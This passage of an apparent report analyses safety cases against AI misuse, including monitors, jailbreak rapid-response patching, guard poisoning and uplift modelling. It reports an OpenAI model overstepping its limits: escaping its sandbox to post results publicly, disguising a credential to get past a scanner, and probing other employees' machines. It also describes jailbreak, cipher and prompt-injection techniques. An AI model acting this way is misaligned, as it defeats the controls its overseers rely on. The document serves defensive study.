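Here C is the number of harmful actions reviewers confirm in a day, and s is the share of real flags they reach. With ranked flags, Larch's team confirms six, reaches two-thirds of the real flags and has a miss rate of 10%, which gives the correct total of ten. If C doubles the following month, harm may have doubled, or the developer may have improved its monitor. Repeating the planted tests helps the developer tell which has happened.

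Some developers might tolerate a fairly high miss rate, reasoning that serious harm takes many steps. If each of five steps had an independent 10% chance of escaping the monitor, all five would escape only once in 100,000 attempts. Anthropic's August report contains a related argument, which Mowshowitz paraphrases as saying that a model would have to think about its plan so much that it would get caught at least once. He is sceptical, partly because a dangerous kind of misbehaviour might look the same as the kinds Anthropic already detects and tolerates. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a monitor that misses one step of a plan will probably miss the next for the same reason.

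### OpenAI's monitor for whole sequences

A sequence of actions can also be harmful even when each action looks acceptable. OpenAI encountered this problem with an internal model that it described in July 2026. It had designed the model, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

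In one exercise, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service, but the exercise's public instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to limit what it can reach) and posted the results publicly. In another task, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt, the model disguised the credential and told the user in its comments that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

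While access was paused, OpenAI based its new evaluations on these failures. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained the model to remember them better. The new monitor checks the whole session for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue.

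To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention.

The replay resembles a planted-case test with unusually realistic cases, because the model had behaved this way in use. But OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to such failures, so the replay is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI gave no counts, and it acknowledges that the model does not necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour in a replay. Some of the misses do not sound minor. In one, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission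 to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI has also kept adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions, and unless it repeats the replay after each adjustment, the results apply to an older version.

A user who reviews flagged actions knows what the task was and can often answer within minutes, so the company needs no large central queue. But users want their work finished and may get used to clicking "continue". User review would be close to useless for Larch's misuse branch, where the user may be the attacker.

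### Thirty days of conversations

Harm can also be spread over many sessions and accounts, and a monitor can connect them only if the data has been kept. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models, including Fable 5, for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, for example when somebody keeps varying a prompt until one version works. Espionage and data extortion campaigns can be even harder to recognise from single requests. The rule mainly affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep no data, since consumer plans already involved retention.

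In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* gave a further reason. The company suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so it tries to make universal jailbreaks very expensive and to detect and shut down the successful ones quickly. It uses the retained data to research and mitigate jailbreaks.

By default, no Anthropic staff can read the data. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. On consumer plans, Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven years.

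Many business customers still objected. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the requirement overrode companies' existing zero-retention agreements and allowed no opt-out. Some of these companies must legally restrict who sees their data, so careful access rules at Anthropic would not solve their problem. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

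Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to November 2026, still gives 30 days as the default minimum for data retention. Eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention for a limited time, until Anthropic's replacement is ready. The headline of CX Today's September article on the reversal, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, therefore overstates the change. While the exemption lasts, Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check these customers' traffic, but Anthropic has no stored conversations in which to look for slower patterns. A developer in this position would have to treat those customers separately in its safety case.

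Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of it and send any flags to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system, Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI requires customers who combine Private Safety Processing with zero retention to set up storage they control.

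These designs address much of the privacy objection, but they move review from the developer to the customer. A bank's security team is well placed to recognise a stolen password or an agent that has exceeded its instructions. But if nobody reports the verdict back, the developer gets no training example from it and cannot count it in C. OpenAI may have to decide whether to act against an account without seeing what caused the alert. The flag may also go to a review team controlled by the people misusing the model.

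Thirty days is also shorter than some lapses. If Larch's developer discovers in September that a jailbreak has worked since May, it can search only the past month's unflagged conversations. A long review queue causes a similar problem, because after 200 days a flagged conversation may still be stored, but the unflagged ones that would explain it have been deleted.

### What outsiders can check

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how many flags its monitors raise each day or how long a flag waits for review. The closest published figure for review volume is the 50 trajectories a week that Anthropic's researchers read, which covers only internal use. For its products, Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one in ten appeals succeeded, but that is not the false-alarm rate,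 because users who appeal are probably not typical of everyone Anthropic bans. The figures also combine every kind of violation, so a reviewer can learn little from them about catastrophic misuse.

AI companies' written commitments on risk treatment and internal auditing are generally weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk treatment, which includes continuous monitoring, was 21%, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores cover only written commitments. Some companies may do more than they promise, but outsiders cannot easily check.

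Tests by outsiders with inside access are more informative. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew partly on such a test to assess whether AI companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR considered it plausible that the agents had the means, the motive and, given the safeguards at the time, the opportunity to start one.

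METR has also tested the monitoring systems of both companies. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In an earlier test, one METR employee took three weeks to find several vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal systems, some of which Anthropic had fixed by August.

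## Jailbreak rapid response: learning to block an attack from a few examples

When reviewers confirm that a subscriber has jailbroken Larch, the developer can ban the account, but the jailbreak still works for anyone else who knows it. To end the lapse, the developer has to block the technique, including versions nobody has tried yet. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do this that can start from a single example. People had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release, and a decade of computer vision research on resisting deliberately misleading images had made little progress. Peng and colleagues therefore suggested that developers watch for successful jailbreaks and quickly train their safeguards to recognise them, instead of expecting a fixed safeguard to withstand every attack.

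### From one jailbreak to an updated guard

The method updates the input guard, the classifier that checks requests before they reach the main model. Suppose somebody gets Larch to write malware by presenting the request as homework for a made-up programming course. The developer would then take five steps:

1. An automated check or a human reviewer notices the harmful answer, and the developer saves the conversation.
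2. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works and writes variants that ask for other harmful things in the same way. One variant might present a phishing campaign as homework. Peng and colleagues call this step jailbreak proliferation.
3. The developer trains the guard on the original jailbreak, the variants and a similar number of harmless requests.
4. The developer sets the threshold above which the guard blocks a request. Peng and colleagues chose one that kept the system's refusal rate where it had been before the update.
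5. The developer deploys the updated guard. The main model stays the same, which saves a lot of time and money.

A model that refuses harmful requests may also refuse to write jailbreaks. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, as the generator and got around its refusals by writing the first words of its answers. They had it attempt 1,000 variants for each family of attacks. For the guard, they trained Llama Guard 2, a much smaller Meta model, on about 5,000 or 6,000 attacks and as many harmless queries.

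### Five defences compared

Training the guard is one of five defences that Peng and colleagues compared, all of which make use of the generated variants.

| Defence | How it works | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | A language model writes a text-matching pattern for each known attack, and the system blocks any request that matches one | Strong on the same attacks, much weaker on unseen variants |
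| Guard fine-tuning | The developer trains the guard on the attacks, as described above | Best on both, with the smallest rise in refusals |
| Embedding classifier | One model turns each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a simple statistical classifier sorts the lists | Weakened considerably on unseen variants |
| Few-shot guard | The guard sees the five most similar known attacks next to each new request | Lost less on unseen variants than patterns or embeddings did |
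| Defence prompt | A language model writes a reminder about safety principles, and the system adds it to requests that resemble a known attack | Sometimes better on unseen variants than on the same attacks |

The benchmark used six families of attacks: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. The main target models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The researchers showed a defence one or more successful attacks from each family, then tested it on the same kind of attack with different harmful requests and on a variant it had not seen. In the Cipher family, for example, they showed the defence requests written in a Caesar cipher or as character codes, then tested it on requests in Morse code.

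With one example from each family, guard fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the same attacks and more than 15 on unseen variants. If half of all attempts had worked before the update, about 0.2% of the same attacks and 3% of the variants would still have worked afterwards. This gap matters for a safety case because attackers whose jailbreak is blocked will try variants of it.

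The researchers measured refusals of harmless requests on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT queries. All five defences increased refusals, though guard fine-tuning only slightly. The harmless half of the guard's training data also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the good result is probably due in part to the guard's training on similar queries. Larch's subscribers mostly send code, so its developer would need to repeat the measurement on ordinary coding requests.

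These results are from 2024, on older and much weaker models than a safety case would cover today. The attacks came from published research rather than from people trying to break a particular product. The ranking of the defences may well carry over to newer systems, but a current safety case should not use the factor of 240.

### What the variants contribute

Without generated variants, guard fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 12% across the same attacks and the unseen ones. With 1,000 attempted variants per family, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The researchers kept the training set the same size by repeating the original example as needed, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples. Regular expressions and the embedding classifier roughly halved their attack success rates. The defence prompt did better than guard fine-tuning when there were no variants, but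 adding variants hardly improved it.

Using a stronger generator helped less than generating more variants. Peng and colleagues tried generators ranging in size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Replacing the weakest with the strongest reduced the attack success rate against guard fine-tuning by about 40%, although not every step up was an improvement, and the other defences gained very little. A developer with a limited budget should probably generate more variants before paying for a better generator.

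Many of the variants did not match the intended request. One was supposed to be a request for bomb-making instructions, but was instead about how to build a device for warning a community about emergencies. Training on this example would teach the guard to treat a fairly innocent request as an attack. The method still worked well on average, so it evidently tolerates some bad examples.

### From a benchmark to a working product

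The benchmark tests only one round of repair, but a deployed guard may need dozens. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) covers ten months, with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from 2023. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Weekly retraining largely prevented this decline, even when the detector labelled its own training data without human checks. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless queries, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for one that was never retrained. Retraining on human labels gave the same result. Piet and colleagues say self-labelling worked because public jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's new ones resembled the old ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly.

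The same detector did badly on two new types of computer-generated attack that were absent from the data, catching only 10% of the successful attacks of one type and 14% of the other. Self-labelling cannot fix this weakness, because the detector labels most of the new attacks as harmless and then trains on those labels.

The best evidence from a deployed product comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the update process Sangfor has used for its commercial guard since April 2026. The process resembles that of Peng and colleagues but has more checks. Staff first confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless, and another stage checks the labels. The system then trains a new guard on the data it has kept from this and earlier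 rounds, and tests it on both the new threat and the old ones.

A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas Sangfor's staff had needed 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months, the process handled 14 of 15 new threats without further human help. It could not do this for an attack in a language with little training text, because the models that write the samples are weak in such languages.

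Sangfor reported these figures itself, and most of the tests use its own customers' traffic. But the updated guard also did well on three sets of attacks reproduced from other people's research, which makes it less likely that the guard had only memorised Sangfor's examples. The process currently handles only a single request or exchange. Much of the risk from Larch comes from sessions with hundreds of steps, where the first harmful step may be hard to identify, so the Sangfor result supports Larch's safety case only for short conversations.

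Many systems remain vulnerable to familiar techniques. In tests for the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time on average, while encoding tricks and similar techniques did so 12% to 15% of the time. These rates include some requests that would have produced unsafe answers without a jailbreak. Still, role-play is one of the oldest techniques, and developers have plenty of examples for training a guard against it.

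### Updates that block harmless requests

Each update can make the guard slightly more likely to block harmless requests. If each one raised the false-alarm rate by 0.02 percentage points, no single update would look like a problem, but 50 updates in a year would add one percentage point. Larch would then block one more harmless request in every hundred.

The Sangfor record is fairly reassuring on this point. Before its update for role-play attacks, the guard blocked 67% of the harmless role-play requests in the test. Afterward it blocked under 2% of them, and still caught 98% of the harmful ones. Ming and colleagues also tracked the guard's scores on six general benchmarks over six rounds of updates. Five scores rose, and the sixth fell by a quarter of a point. One of the five was on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

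The choice of harmless training examples seems to explain much of this. Random harmless queries are not very useful for training a guard to recognise help with illegal gambling, because a guard that blocks everything about gambling could still classify them correctly. Ming and colleagues instead generate harmless requests on the same subject, such as how to discourage illegal gambling.

Two studies suggest that developers should retrain a guard on examples it already handles well, not only on the mistakes that reviewers find. In the Sangfor experiments, dropping the examples that the guard already handled well lowered its result by eight or nine points on a 100-point score that combines misses and false alarms. Piet and colleagues found something similar when they retrained their detector each week on only the half of the data it was least certain about. It caught 97.8% of jailbreaks, slightly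 fewer than the 98.0% caught by a detector that they never retrained.

Self-labelling also failed to help when it started with only one week of human-labelled data instead of a month. The self-trained detector then did slightly worse than the fixed one at the same false-alarm rate, although retraining on human labels still worked very well. Errors in the first labels probably carried over into later rounds.

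Sangfor's release rule could also allow a slow decline, because it compares each new version only with the one just before it. The rule accepts a version only if no earlier threat's score has fallen by more than five points, so a score could fall four points in every round without breaking it. This did not happen in the six published rounds, where the score on the first threat ended less than half a point below its starting level. Larch's developer could prevent such a decline by also comparing each version's scores with the best earlier ones.

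### Poisoned examples

When a guard is updated by learning from attackers' messages, attackers gain some influence over it. According to *Rapid Poison*, Anthropic uses the rapid-response framework in its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it applies to models that could seriously help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The paper describes how an attacker could use this framework against the developer running it.

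The attacker sends a real jailbreak that also contains instructions for the model that will write the variants. When the developer captures the jailbreak and passes it to that model, the model may follow the instructions and write variants that suit the attacker. Security researchers call this kind of trick prompt injection. The poisoned variants can have either of two effects:

- The guard starts blocking harmless requests that have some feature, such as a particular keyword or format. If the attacker got a popular programming library's name into the variants, the guard might block everyone who uses that library.
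- The guard starts letting jailbreaks through when they contain some chosen concept. The attacker makes sure that none of the harmful variants mention, say, gardening. Gardening then appears only in the harmless half of the training data, and the guard learns to treat it as a sign of safety.

The second attack worked even with jailbreak techniques that the guard had learned to block. Both attacks changed nearly all of the verdicts they targeted by poisoning 1% of the training data. In Peng and colleagues' setup, 1% would be about 120 samples. A single captured jailbreak could lead to 1,000 variants, so an attacker whose instructions affected one variant in eight would poison enough data.

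Human confirmation may not be enough protection here, although Ming and colleagues say they keep it partly to make their process hard to poison. The captured message really is a jailbreak, so a reviewer asked only whether it is one will correctly say yes. Checking the variants' labels would not help much either, since the harmful variants really are harmful. The developer would have to check the whole batch for features that are suspiciously common or absent, and preferably remove any instructions from captured messages before another model reads them.

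Removing people from the process altogether would make poisoning easier. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for new jailbreak datasets on a schedule, chooses them partly by popularity, and updates its records without human intervention. An attacker could publish a poisoned dataset and try to make it look popular. Fully automatic updates may be worthwhile for minor harms, where speed matters more than an occasional bad update, but they would be hard to defend in a safety case about catastrophic misuse.

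### Jailbreaks that nobody notices

The method depends on somebody noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues explicitly assume that a developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, even if it could not do so in time to stop it. This is plausible up to a point, since a later review can be more thorough. But the researchers gave each defence its examples, so the experiments measured how well a defence learns from a known attack, not how many attacks a developer would discover.

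Suppose that Larch's reviewers notice a new jailbreak in 1% of the cases where someone uses it. If a thousand people a day use one that is circulating on a forum, the developer will find it within hours. If one group keeps a jailbreak private and uses it 20 times, the probability that the developer ever notices is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

This method therefore works worst against private jailbreaks, and the people who keep them private may well be the most serious attackers.

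Unnoticed attacks also limit how much a better update can achieve. Let f be the share of harmful answers that come from jailbreaks the developer has found and patched, measured as it would be without the patches. If a patch cuts an attack's success by a factor of 240, the share of harmful answers that remains is

(1 − f) + f/240

With f at 80%, about 20.3% of the harm remains, and a perfect patch would only lower that to 20%. The developer therefore gains almost nothing from improving the patch and a lot from finding more of the attacks.

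In the Sangfor study, Ming and colleagues compared their process with *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which updates itself when requests look unusual. Two of the six new threats involved misinformation written as ordinary text. These requests didn't look unusual, so AdaptiveGuard never started an update and its performance on them never improved.

Sangfor's process has a similar limit. It can find new subjects of harm by grouping conversations that differ from its training data, but it flags a group to humans only if the group contains at least 30 conversations. For new jailbreak techniques, Sangfor relies on customers' reports, its own red team, research papers and security forums. Its record includes only the 15 threats that somebody noticed, so 14 out of 15 is the success rate for repairs, not for protection as a whole.

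Piet and colleagues tried to detect new jailbreaks by their effects instead of their wording. When the model gives an answer that looks harmful, their monitor separates the request from the text around it, puts ten other harmful requests into that text, and sends them to a test model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the text as a universal jailbreak. It caught 51% and 79% of successful attacks of the two new types, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-trained detector.

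This is an improvement, but the monitor starts only if another classifier flags the first answer as harmful. An attacker can make that harder by asking for the answer in cipher. Of the 28 jailbreaks collected for *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) from bug bounties, government red teams and research papers, 19 used ciphers to disguise requests and answers. Harmful code from Larch could also look much like ordinary code, with no offensive language for a classifier to detect.

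Developers can also look for jailbreaks outside their own traffic. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that pays for reported jailbreaks and buys them on black markets when they cost less than a novice attacker might spend. Its red team keeps working after release and searches the same forums that attackers use. These measures would find jailbreaks that are for sale or in circulation, and might find a private one if the red team thought of the same idea. Peng and colleagues say that monitoring works better if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious users. Attackers may also test a jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear, which gives the developer an early chance to notice it.

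### Attackers who adapt to each patch

After an update, an attacker can study what the guard now blocks and look for something it doesn't. The unseen variants in the benchmark imitate this, but the researchers chose them without looking for weaknesses in the updated guard. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works might design attacks to evade it, and call for more research. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector.

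Even at the 1.3% attack success rate that guard fine-tuning achieved with the full set of variants, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts resemble each other, so the true chance is probably lower for a lazy attacker, but it could be higher for one who learns from each failure. If Larch's developer bans accounts after a few blocked requests, 100 attempts may require dozens of accounts.

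A developer can test this before release. Clymer and colleagues point out that ordinary red-teaming provides little evidence about patching, because red-teamers may find too few jailbreaks to exercise it. They suggest editing each jailbreak that someone finds into many versions and giving each version to a different red-teamer, so that the developer gets many trials of the patching process from each jailbreak instead of one. For Larch, this would be direct evidence for the claim that repairs work on variants of a problem as well as on the original.

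The test also has to match the pace of real misuse. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours. A red-teamer who found a universal jailbreak could get every test request answered on the first afternoon, whereas a real novice might use only a few answers a day. The developer therefore also runs an update during the test whenever a red-teamer gets three harmful answers. Three may be reasonable for slow laboratory work, but it is far too low for Larch, since a coding agent can use dozens of answers within an hour.

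Peng and colleagues present rapid response as an alternative to building robust safeguards, although they concede that it may be inadequate on its own when one harmful answer could cause substantial damage. Using both seems more sensible, as in the example by Clymer and colleagues, which combines refusal training, classifiers, account bans, bounties and patching. Strong safeguards also let the developer learn from failed attempts before any attack succeeds.

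### Models that cannot be patched

Rapid response works only while the developer controls the guard. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and the developer cannot force them to update a guard or use one at all. Two of the three main models in the 2024 benchmark, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, are open-weight. The results for them apply to a company that offers the model as a service behind its own guard, but not to downloaded copies, which an attacker could run without the guard.

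The developer of an open-weight model can train a later version to resist a known jailbreak, but anyone who has kept the old version can still use it. The developer also doesn't see users' conversations, so it would usually learn about a new jailbreak only if someone published it. Clymer and colleagues limit their safety case to models that people reach through a developer's own service. For open-weight models, they mention a different argument, that releasing them would help society defend itself enough to offset the danger, for example by finding and fixing weaknesses in software. If Larch's developer released the weights, it would have to make a similar argument or show that Larch could not provide dangerous help even without safeguards.

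## How quickly a developer must respond

A patch that blocks every variant of a jailbreak can still come too late. The developer's deadline depends on how long attackers need to turn harmful answers into harm. Clymer and colleagues try to estimate this time in the example misuse safety case they published in May 2025. Their hypothetical developer allows itself a grace period of one month between noticing a rise in risk and bringing the risk back down.

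### The claims and the policies

The case concerns an AI assistant that could give real help with large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Clymer and colleagues do not specify the kind of harm, although some of their evidence refers to developing pathogens. They consider only novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An effort counts as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

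The main claims fit together like this:

- C0: The assistant does not raise a certain class of risks above a threshold, which the developer sets as an amount of expected harm.
  - C1: The assistant could raise those risks only by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
  - C2: If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk from that pathway stays below the threshold.
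    - The developer corrects its deployment within one month of identifying a rise in risk.
    - Its tests give a cautious upper estimate of the risk one month ahead.
    - That estimate is below the threshold.
  - C3: The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective for as long as the assistant is in use.

C1 would be false for Larch, which could also do harm without any user's help, so a combined case could use this argument only in its misuse branch. Even there, the developer would need a separate argument about skilled attackers.

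Three policies support C2:

1. The developer tests the safeguards before release, and releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
2. It keeps testing while the assistant is in use.
3. If a test predicts that risk will cross the threshold, it corrects the deployment within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

The third policy depends on the second. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the paper, recommends a continuous signal of risk, for example from ongoing tests or a jailbreak bounty. A developer that tested only once a quarter could lose almost three months before its grace period began.

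### Measuring the effort of getting past safeguards

To estimate risk, the developer first measures how much work the safeguards add for an attacker. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of the pathway, and red-teamers try to get the assistant to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer then plots requests answered against time spent evading the safeguards.

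A curve of answers obtained against time spent is more informative than a verdict of "broken" or "not broken". One red-teamer might need six weeks to get the first answer and an afternoon to get the other 99, a pattern typical of a universal jailbreak. Another might need half a day for every answer. Both took a similar time in total, but only the first has a method that would save the next attacker six weeks.

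Red-teamers who keep getting banned spend less time looking for jailbreaks, so the developer doesn't ban anyone in the main test. It tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that red-teamers cannot try.

Several choices make the estimate more cautious. Red-teamers can start with the easiest requests, while a novice needs the answers in a useful order. Red-teamers are also more skilled than novices on average, and the developer pays them well for success. The developer then combines the red-teamers' curves and extends them beyond the hours they worked.

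### The uplift model

The uplift model converts these curves into an estimate of risk. Uplift is the extra harm to expect because the assistant exists:

U = R(post) − R(none)

R(post) = a · D · ∫₀^∞ p_post(t) · f(t) dt

R(none) = a · D · ∫₀^∞ p_none(t) · f(t) dt

The symbols have these meanings:

- U is the uplift, in expected harm per year.
- R(post) is the expected harm per year with the safeguarded assistant available, and R(none) is the expected harm with no assistant.
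- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from one successful attempt.
- t is the time a novice puts into an attempt, and f(t) is the probability density of that time across novices.
- p_post(t) is the probability that an attempt of length t succeeds with the safeguarded assistant, and p_none(t) is the same probability with no assistant.

The paper's equation for R(none) uses p_pre, the probability of success with an unsafeguarded assistant, where p_none should be. This must be a mistake, because the paper defines p_none for this purpose. With p_pre, U would compare the assistant with and without its safeguards, and would be negative whenever the safeguards slowed anyone down.

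Experts estimate p_none directly and use tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities to estimate p_pre. The red team's results then link p_pre to p_post:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests the assistant has answered, Q is the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total number of days spent evading safeguards to get r answers. The equation treats safeguards only as a delay. A novice with r answers has the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but gets those answers E(r) days later with them.

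Suppose that a novice needs 100 answers and would make five requests a day. Without safeguards, this takes 100/5 = 20 days. Evading the safeguards adds 60 days, for a total of 80. Novices start 20 attempts a year, of which half last at least 20 days and 5% last at least 80. An attempt that gets all 100 answers succeeds 10% of the time, and one that falls short always fails. The expected number of successes per year is

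without safeguards: 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.0

with safeguards: 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1

To get the uplift, the developer still has to subtract the successes expected with no assistant. If the same work took 100 days using books and websites, and 2% of attempts lasted that long, there would be 0.04 such successes a year. The safeguarded assistant would then add 0.06 successes a year, which the developer multiplies by D.

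The safeguards in this example reduce risk because most people give up before getting past them, but they never stop anyone who keeps going. The result therefore depends heavily on f(t), for which the main evidence is expert opinion. If 15% of attempts, rather than 5%, lasted 80 days, expected successes would triple.

An average evasion time can also be misleading. Suppose half the novices know where to find a working jailbreak and need no extra time, while the other half need 120 extra days. The average is still 60, but the first half alone would produce 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 successes a year, five times the earlier figure. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by treating E(r) as a random variable.

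They acknowledge that some of the model's six assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all six conservative. That would be harder for a coding agent like Larch than for a chat assistant.

| Assumption | How it might fail for Larch |
|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in under two weeks | A cyberattack may take an afternoon |
| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | News of a jailbreak may set off many at once |
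| Attempts are independent | Attackers share code and answers |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | Larch may also make a successful attack more damaging |
| Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | They may take the most closely guarded questions to another model |
| Novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | An agent can use hundreds of answers a day |

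### A universal jailbreak appears

The model so far describes a steady state, so Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment to find out how fast risk would rise if the safeguards failed. In the simulation, novices begin their attempts at random times, and the safeguards slow their progress. Then a universal jailbreak appears, and everyone progresses as fast as they would with an unsafeguarded assistant. People partway through an attempt keep the progress they have made. The researchers ran the simulation many times and combined the results into a graph of annualised risk.

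Risk rose after the jailbreak appeared, crossed the threshold about three months later and eventually settled at a higher level. A one-month grace period was therefore short enough that the developer would have time to restrict access to the assistant even if nobody could find a patch.

This result holds only for the parameters they chose. They describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters and call the choice of one month arbitrary. In the invented example above, a novice who started on the day the jailbreak appeared could finish 20 days later, and after that, successes would occur at a rate of 1.0 a year. If the threshold were 0.5 a year, a one-month grace period would be too long.

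For the argument to work, the developer needs

time to notice + time to correct < time until risk crosses the threshold

If the right-hand side is three months and correction takes one, the developer has about two months to notice the jailbreak. But the paper is inconsistent about when the month for correction starts. The policy counts from when the developer identifies the risk, while a footnote also counts the time taken to notice it. One version of the claim starts the month when risk is rising towards the threshold, and another starts it when risk is already above the threshold, which would allow the developer to exceed its own limit for a month.

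The simulation adds three assumptions to the model's six. One is that the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards after the jailbreak, which is probably too pessimistic because the developer could still ban accounts. Another is that a novice's rate of progress depends only on the assistant and the novice's current chance of success. This is doubtful because two people with the same chance may be stuck on different things. For example, someone who has finished the practical work and lacks one answer will benefit from a jailbreak immediately.

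The weakest assumption is that the jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts, or when. A well-publicised jailbreak gives people a reason to start, and they would all start at about the same time. R is proportional to a, so tripling the attempts would triple the risk.

The paper's pseudo-code seems to double-count the progress a novice makes before the jailbreak. If the program that produced the graph did the same, the graph overstates the later risk, and the real delay under those parameters would be longer than three months.

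### Attempts already under way

In the invented example, a novice has about half of the 100 answers by day 40 of 80, assuming the evasion work is spread evenly. If a universal jailbreak appears that day, the other 50 answers take ten days, and the novice finishes on day 50 instead of day 80.

At 20 attempts a year, about 4.4 will have started in the 80 days before the jailbreak. Any that continue will finish within 20 days of the jailbreak. If a quarter continue, there will be 1.1 finished attempts and 0.11 expected successes in those 20 days, about as many successes as the safeguards would normally allow in a year.

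The published simulation includes people who are partway through, but its pseudo-code has no repair step, so it cannot estimate how long risk stays high after a patch. Users keep the answers they got before the patch. A novice who has collected 90 needs only ten more, and may get those from another model or wait for the next jailbreak. Larch's developer could search its stored conversations for such people and report the worst cases to the police, but it would have to do so before the 30-day retention period ended.

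### Harms that take hours

Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to justify where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. They also expect that a developer could not update its safeguards quickly enough against some faster threats, which they leave to future work.

Larch mostly belongs in this category. Once a universal jailbreak is public, E(r) is close to zero, so the delay is roughly r/Q. At five requests a day, 100 requests take 20 days, but an agent can easily send 50 an hour and finish in two hours. Even a developer that updated its guard every 24 hours would usually be too late to stop the agent.

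The SC Media commentary *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* gives a real example of this speed. Its author's team used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to study a security patch for Drupal, a system for running websites. The team had prepared in advance because Drupal had announced that the patch was coming. They had a working attack 51 minutes after Drupal published it, and a person had to step in once when Claude got stuck. The author estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

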